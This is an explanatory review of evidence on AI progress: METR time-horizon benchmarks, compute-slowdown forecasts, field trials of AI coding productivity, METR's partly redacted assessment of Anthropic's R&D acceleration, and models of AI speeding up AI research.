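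OpenAI's own figures partly support him. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to the Russian article. A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives a rough time horizon for each date. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have started giving the agents different work as the models improved. On this evidence, METR's tests exaggerate what models can do in real research and how quickly they are becoming dependable. The tests are less misleading about how quickly the tasks that models can sometimes complete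 are getting longer.

A fixed gap between test performance and real work would delay a forecast but not invalidate it. If performance on real work were always 33 times lower than on the tests, the delay would be five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. A widening gap would delay later milestones more, but Naam's data cover too few months to show how much more.

Second Thoughts concludes that METR's trend is little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The tasks exclude areas where models do badly and may improve more slowly, much as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors. Witkin goes further and finds it hard to say what of substance the graph measures. His conclusion is too strong for forecasts about coding. An automated coder would work mostly on software, and a model that fails an eight-hour programming exercise is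 unlikely to manage a real project of the same length. Long horizons on these tasks are therefore a reasonable requirement for automating an AI company's programming. But the critics are right that the graph can't be used to date AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which includes the work of lawyers and accountants.

### If compute growth slows

All these projections assume that whatever caused past growth will continue. Compute grew exponentially over the same years, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens if that growth slows.

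Their model has two parts. First, a model's time horizon Y depends on its effective compute. Second, researchers raise algorithmic efficiency, A, by running experiments, which also use compute. If E is the compute for experiments, the rate of algorithmic progress is:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This β is separate from the slope in METR's curve. A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last, and λ sets how much extra experimental compute helps. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, then:

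growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms held fixed. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of horizons, and a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

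One test of whether ε is constant used models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms hardly differ within each family, so compute accounts for most of the difference in performance. Over about four orders of magnitude, a straight line with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation in log horizons, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The estimated ε was about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

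Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon has further to grow, so more of its growth comes after compute slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years later than on the simple trend instead of two.

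The most important assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. This rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research without more compute. Including human researchers as a second factor makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Large numbers of capable AI researchers could change the result much more.

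The fixed link between horizons and compute has also weakened since then. Horizons have been doubling about every four months instead of seven, and METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, Infobae reports. On the present trend, models would pass a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth begins, and at 80% reliability around early 2028, just as it begins. The projected delay would then apply mainly to work that is longer or requires more reliability, or to real tasks on which models do worse than on METR's tests. If horizons instead return to the seven-month trend, models would still be more than a year from a one-month horizon at 80% reliability when compute growth begins to slow, and much of the projected delay could return.

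## Trials and field studies of AI at work

Higher benchmark scores indicate progress toward a milestone only if the ability they measure carries over to the work the milestone requires. Researchers have tested this by measuring what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. Forecasters use these studies mainly to estimate labour uplift, the factor by which AI makes individual workers more productive. They need that estimate to work out how much AI speeds up its own development.

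### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers and the AI tools of February to June 2025. The programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

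The researchers defined the tasks before randomizing them because AI can inflate other measures of output. With AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which would have looked like a large gain in a study that counted lines.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

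Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and knew their own code very well. The projects were large and complicated, averaging over a million lines. The AI's output was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The sample was too small to test these explanations separately, and the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could have helped a good deal.

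On METR's own benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, yet it slowed experts down on real tasks only twice that length. Preliminary tests suggested one reason was that agents using the model could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. A program that checks only whether the code works would miss these problems, but a person has to fix them.

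*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three earlier company trials of early code-completion tools, covering 4,867 developers. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The sample is far larger than METR's, but the number of completed tasks can rise when people divide the same work into smaller pieces.

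### Why the follow-up was unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Those savings correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger.

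The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

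A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps the two best tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

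It had also become difficult to time tasks, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering several new designs, but these have drawbacks too. Assigning each person to use AI on all tasks or none would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part, and it would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

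The baseline may also change between trials. A researcher on the first trial pointed out, in a comment on Willison's programming blog, that people with a lot of AI experience may become worse at working without it. A later trial could then find a larger speed-up partly because the comparison group had lost some of this skill.

### What workers report

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of the work produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

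AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend half a week on analysis that AI doesn't speed up, and the other half using AI to build charts that would have taken two and a half weeks by hand. The week's output would have taken three weeks without AI, so the speed gain is threefold. But without AI, the researcher would have spent the whole week on analysis. If the charts are worth 90% of a week's analysis, the week's output is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 times what it would have been without AI. METR argues that the value gain is closer to what matters for AI research, though it is harder for people to judge.

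METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with more to say about AI may have been more likely to reply.

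The respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different people answering different questions. But people in that trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80), and dividing a reported gain of 2 by the same factor would leave about 1.3. Nobody knows whether the bias has stayed that size, so this is a rough check, not a correction to apply to every survey. Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast, but METR called their answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

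### From written code to finished software

Studies that use company records can count what people did instead of relying on their impressions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues usually review before it goes into the product.

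By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Because some of that rise might have happened without AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This gave a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026.

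There was only weak evidence that the target also led people to inflate whatever the company counted. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of project code) created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits with METR's trial, whose projects were ten years old on average.

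The company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, but He and colleagues could not rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

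Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI through to the software that developers released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

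| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of software development combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs is 0.25, which is low and means that one can't easily replace the other. Extra code is therefore of little use without extra people to check it and decide what to do with it.

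A standard formula with this elasticity shows how the gain shrinks:

Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the output of a stage, X is the input from the previous stage, and H is human effort. The equal weights are illustrative. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Multiplying X by 2.8 while H stays the same raises Y to only 1.24. A second stage of the same kind reduces the gain to about 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the first stage's output by at most 26%.

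This discount applies only while people are needed at the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI. If AI could do that work well, output might rise sharply even if AI got no better at writing code. A forecaster who multiplies every future coding gain by the ratio of releases to commits would miss that jump.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them. A forecaster can't infer much about an AI company from either problem, because the company needs software for its own experiments and doesn't have to find an audience for it. The study does not cover such internal software, but the bottlenecks it describes are still relevant, because AI researchers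 also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

### AI agents with an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those later stages directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the original researchers graded the result. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments.

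The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, some of them close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both finished with more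 than half of their model budget unspent.

A second run of one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar problems, although this agent ran out of money in just over two days. So the software around Claude probably doesn't explain the failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent. The original researchers also spent far more than six days on their papers. More time might not have helped the AI, given the unspent budgets, but the study does not show how a human team would have done under the same limits.

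Even so, the split between engineering and judgement suggests that an automated coder could arrive well before a superhuman AI researcher, which would need both. METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement in newer models. Companies may still make fast progress without this kind of judgement, since AI research also includes improving models against a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of frontier development is open-ended.

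### How quickly the results age

If time horizons double every four months, a study that takes a year from its first task to publication will cover models with one-eighth the time horizon of those in use when it is published. The 19% slowdown that METR measured is therefore a poor estimate of how AI affects programmers now, and by February 2026 METR thought programmers were probably getting more help from AI than before. The evidence that people misjudge their own speed may stay relevant for longer, because it concerns people's judgement more than any particular model.

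Shorter studies would be more current, but they can miss gains that take time to appear. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI and 1.99 times after nine months. Better models came out during those months. When the researchers tried to measure the effect of each release, a fictitious release dated August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Forecasters therefore cannot tell from this study how much of the gain came from better models and how much from practice or wider use.

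Repeating the same test on successive models would help separate these causes. Repeating a trial is becoming harder when it requires a group of people to work without AI, but the test that Kirgis and colleagues devised doesn't need such a group. They plan to run it on more papers, with stronger models including Claude Opus 5.

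## Evidence from inside AI companies

Most studies of AI at work cover people who do not build frontier models. The companies that build them have better evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development, because they can observe their unreleased models, experiments and researchers, but they publish little of it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its evidence and estimate AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress rather than the work of individuals. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

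METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. According to the commentator Zvi, who quotes the assessment at length on his blog, thezvi, the material METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

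### A steeper line on the company's index

METR's main public evidence is that progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's explanation that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

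METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index. Most project staff think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the team disagreed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

The chart includes three recent models that the public has not seen. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. (A system card is the document about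 capabilities and safety that a company publishes with a model.)

A jump could still explain part of the steeper line. Rodriguez reports that Ord argues Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before without that gain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redraws the chart and shows that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

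The difference matters for forecasts because a jump doesn't repeat every year. The recent line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier line, which must have risen by about 15. If the underlying rate is now 1.4 times the old one, it accounts for about 21 of last year's 29 points, and the jump from Mythos accounts for the other eight. A milestone that is 12 months away at the 1.9-fold rate would be about 16 months away at the 1.4-fold rate, unless another very large training run brings a second jump.

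The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index is only the part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR also says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This is a fair reply to the claim that Ord has refuted the report, but outsiders cannot judge how strong it is without seeing the redacted evidence.

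METR also repeated the index calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. Bot Mutiny reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out near two. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which matches Ord's figure only by coincidence. METR suggests this result may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, so that some of its later speed was catching up. Alternatively, METR says, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the pooled figure the more misleading one.

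Naam favours the first explanation, and writes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. If so, the 1.9 figure would be a poor guide to when the first company will reach a milestone, since a company can close a gap only once. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding when he checked it against public data, but said he ended up convinced by it.

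### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

To attribute the acceleration to AI, METR first considered other causes, the most obvious of which was compute. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but if compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the index should keep rising at the same rate. Only faster growth in compute would make the index accelerate, and after seeing the company's records, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

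This does not fully answer Ord's objection. Even if compute grows at a steady average rate, the amount used to train models can rise in jumps, with one very large training run after a long period of smaller ones. Progress in a year that includes such a jump would look unusually fast.

METR's finding also covers only training compute. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Spending pays for researchers, experiments and running AI agents as well as training compute, so both findings could be right.

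A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they cannot explain why it has lasted. METR then looked for direct signs of AI's contribution. Researchers said in interviews that AI had sped up work in their areas a lot, and one said they found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

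Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. This timing is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems, because METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's share is therefore least clear at the start of the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would speed progress up by a factor of 1.8. Dividing the speed-up logarithmically, which makes more sense when several causes multiply together, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7. With the same method and the same 80% share, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would give an AI factor of about 1.2, and a speed-up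 of 3 would give about 2.4. The uncertainty about the overall rate therefore matters at least as much as the uncertainty about AI's share.

Almost all of this acceleration comes from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of acceleration, though there were some signs they would soon matter more. According to Rodriguez, researchers reported early signs of AI working autonomously in several parts of the training process.

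METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It says the estimate may also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated real effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

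METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this finding. The finding may be the most important one for forecasts, because without such limits, better AI could speed up research further and produce still better AI. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. The lack of evidence so far does not show that there is no bottleneck.

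### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. The public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

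Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought the company had made the right call. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants AI companies to compete in publishing such information.

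McCandlish's argument is plausible for descriptions of successful research methods. It is harder to apply to summary numbers, such as AI's effect on one stage of training, which would help forecasters without helping competitors reproduce that effect. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material described methods and how much was summary numbers.

They can still learn something from the conclusion itself, to the extent that METR would be more likely to reach it if it were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, and METR then reports that it has. If METR would report this 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the forecaster's probability should rise to 60%. If the second figure were 30%, the probability should rise only to about 33%.

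A false conclusion is less likely because METR took no payment, it could publish its main findings whatever they were, and its team, according to Zvi, had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR depended on data that Anthropic's staff had collected, and no independent group can check the hidden analysis for mistakes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want evidence of rapid progress, but it also had a reason not to want such evidence, which brings the company's safety commitments into force.

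A forecaster also has to avoid counting the hidden evidence more than once. Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's report, so their new dates don't independently confirm it.

A later agreement may make future assessments easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, a much narrower right than it had over the November report.

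### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic has published a regular measure called the R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's role in each area of the company's AI research and development from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but had not reached full autonomy in any area measured.

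A simple calculation relates the share of work that AI leads to the overall speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, the work would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach 1.8, people would also have to do the remaining work about a third faster with AI's help. This check is rough because research also has to wait for compute, but it fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that assistance matters more than autonomous work.

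Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data. In the version Zvi quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Two published data points are a weak basis for such a date. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points gets there around the start of 2027. Both projections also depend on the remaining tasks being no harder to automate than the first ones. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

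Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much coding agents had increased a researcher's output. If each line of code was as useful as before, every economic model he tried implied that the agents alone had more than doubled that output. He notes that others at METR disagree.

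A common formula shows how such a calculation works:

Y = C^s × W^(1−s)

Y is the researcher's output, C is the amount of useful code, W is all other work, and s is coding's share of the value. If s is one-third and W doesn't change, eight times as much useful code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If the extra lines are wordier or less useful, so that useful code only quadruples, output rises by a factor of about 1.6. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers, AI multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3.

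Staff estimates are much higher. The 12-fold average came from informal Slack polls of people using Anthropic's best internal model. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR discounted the answers because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

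OpenAI has published more about what its agents fail to do. In September it said it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It also released its agents' success rates from January to July on internal tasks of different lengths. In November it published a longer, more detailed series.

Naam uses these data and a similar chart from Google to argue that the best-known public charts, which imply that models can reliably do tasks lasting hours, are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI at 16 minutes, even after allowing for failures caused by ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

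These figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI could soon take over research without close supervision. They are weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and mainly describes AI helping people. A researcher who tries ten ideas with AI's help may find a good one sooner even if most of the attempts fail. Anthropic doesn't claim that autonomous agents produced most of its acceleration, which would conflict more directly with these figures. OpenAI's claim about an intern is also compatible with Naam's numbers, since an intern that needs direction and repeated attempts can still save time.

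### The factor-of-two threshold

The estimates matter in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The policy includes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to monitor everything in its AI development and to make its AI harder to steal.

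In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models pass nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer show that they fall short of a threshold.

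A private version of the report was more equivocal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR used the report's figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

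The published figures describe several different things:

| Date | Where the figure comes from | What it describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 system card | Productivity that heavy users of AI reported | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | The company's judgement of its research speed | Below 2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | The company's estimate of its acceleration | At least 1.5 |
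| Autumn 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Growth of AECI compared with the earlier rate | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR | Growth of AECI, with newer internal models | 1.9 |

The figures in the first row appear in *wunan's shortform*, a forum discussion in which one participant did not believe the self-reports. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 reflects additional models on the chart, so it does not show that AI's contribution grew by that amount between the two publications.

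METR staff have gone further than the company's August position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

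Part of the disagreement depends on whether the threshold refers to the total rate of progress or only to the speed-up that AI causes. If it refers to the total rate, METR's central judgement puts Anthropic right at the threshold. The index alone gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two, if its confidence interval is treated as a rough probability distribution. If the threshold counts only the speed-up from AI, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total progress would have to be about 2.3 times as fast as before. METR's figures put Anthropic somewhat below that level, but the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

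McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that by the start of December, the company had stated in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold. It based this conclusion on its current rate of progress and its expectations for its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

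## Models of AI speeding up AI research

METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before covers one year at one company. To use it to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster has to predict whether the pace will stay where it is, keep rising as better AI does more of the research, or fall back once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Forecasters use mathematical models of AI research to compare these possibilities, and modest changes to a model's assumptions can move its dates by years.

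### The feedback loop

Most of these models track software efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute for the same result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. People did most of the research behind that gain. If AI systems do the research instead, better software lets more of them run on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But improvements also become harder to find, so each one takes more research than the last.

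The balance between these two effects depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but research happens twice as fast. The length of each doubling, relative to the last, is:

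2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

If r stays above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency after a finite time, which is 55 months for r = 1.2. Efficiency can't become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how far efficiency could rise before then.

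The formula also leaves out the penalty for working in parallel. A thousand researchers working side by side for a day would achieve less than one working for a thousand days, because they would duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Including this penalty makes the doubling times shrink or grow more slowly, but the threshold stays at r = 1.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not. If r = 0.7, for example, progress would slow down even if AI took over all AI research, unless the supply of chips kept growing.

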